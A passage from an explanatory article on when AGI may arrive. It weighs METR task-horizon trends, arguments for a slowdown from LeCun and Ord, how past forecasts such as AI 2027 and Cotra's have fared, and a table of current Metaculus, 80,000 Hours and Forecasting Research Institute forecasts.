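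They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI automation will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. That is a forecast, so it can't show what AI is able to do now.

Neither side's conclusion gives a date for superintelligence. Chen and colleagues say that AGI doesn't require superintelligence. If they are right, AI has reached general intelligence and still does much of Epoch AI's office work worse than an ordinary employee, so reaching AGI by their definition is little help in predicting what comes next.

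### Reasons to expect slower progress

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. He argues that text contains only a small part of what people and animals know about the physical world, and that predicting tokens doesn't give a system a model of the world it can plan with. If he is right, METR's trend line could keep rising for software tasks without ever extending to work that depends on such a model.

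Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series on AI and computing power, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". One reason to expect a slowdown is that training with rewards becomes harder to scale up as its share of the computing power grows. If this stage uses 1% of the computing power for a new model, a company can give it ten times as much and raise the total by only 9%. Once the stage uses half, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Companies may therefore have had a few years of unrepeatable gains that took little extra computing power.

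*metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026 on the forum LessWrong, expected progress to slow for this reason in 2026 or 2027, but still took the trend to suggest a median of three years to AGI. A tenfold increase each year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same pace that Faisal reports for November. If that figure is right, the slowdown had not begun by then, but Ord's date has not yet arrived.

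### How past forecasts have done

AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, overestimated how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete would grow. Its faster-than-exponential curve reached four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025, as a reader pointed out in the comments on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025). In December, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 27 minutes. Mythos Preview reached about four hours the following spring, so the scenario was a few months early at that point. By November 2026, according to Naam, the scenario had AI completing tasks that take people months, while the newest models METR had measured were at about a week. The project has since revised its forecasts.

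AI 2027 may have underestimated how soon AI would speed up research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi takes METR's findings at Anthropic to mean that AI is speeding up research there about twofold, several months ahead of the scenario. The forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But Naam mentions an analysis by two economists that found faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

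Forecasters who extended the trend more cautiously have also underestimated progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she considered this much too conservative. The November figure of about a working week is at the upper end of her range, though METR used a different set of tasks.

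The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and forecasters with strong records, has found larger errors. In its 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6%, and the median "superforecaster" put it at 2.3%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. In 2026, the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

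Sceptics' predictions have been least accurate when they declared something impossible. In 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By 2023, OpenAI's models could answer questions about this correctly. Most of the failures that seemed in mid-2024 to show a limit on general reasoning also disappeared within months.

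Their doubts about particular dates have held up better. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (May 2025), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis ridiculed a prediction that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest intellectual tasks that take over an hour. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents completed only 23% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks. Those tasks are longer than the prediction's one-hour threshold, but AI does unusually well in that field, so the prediction almost certainly failed.

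The record suggests that trend lines predict benchmark scores better than experts' intuitions do, but are a much worse guide to messy work. Nobody has a track record of successfully forecasting superintelligence, because the only forecasts whose dates have passed predicted it too early.

### Current forecasts

Forecasters also disagree because they mean different things by "AGI". The prediction site Metaculus has questions about two kinds. Its "weakly general" system must pass a fairly easy Turing test, do well on a language puzzle and the mathematics section of an American university entrance test, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Its "first general AI system" must pass a harder Turing test, answer questions across many subjects, write programs and assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

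| Forecaster | What counts as AGI | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The "weakly general" system | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
| 80,000 Hours, October 2026 | Better than humans at almost all cognitive tasks | Before 2035 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
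| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The last two medians apply only if AGI arrives this century, which the institute's panel gave an 80% chance, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%. Their standard for AGI is also much higher than Metaculus's easier one, so a person could consistently believe both the 2028 and 2050 dates.

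A stricter definition of general AI isn't always closer to superintelligence. Metaculus's "first general AI system" must be able to assemble a model car, which requires a robot. A system could outdo every scientist and lawyer in the world and still not meet that requirement.
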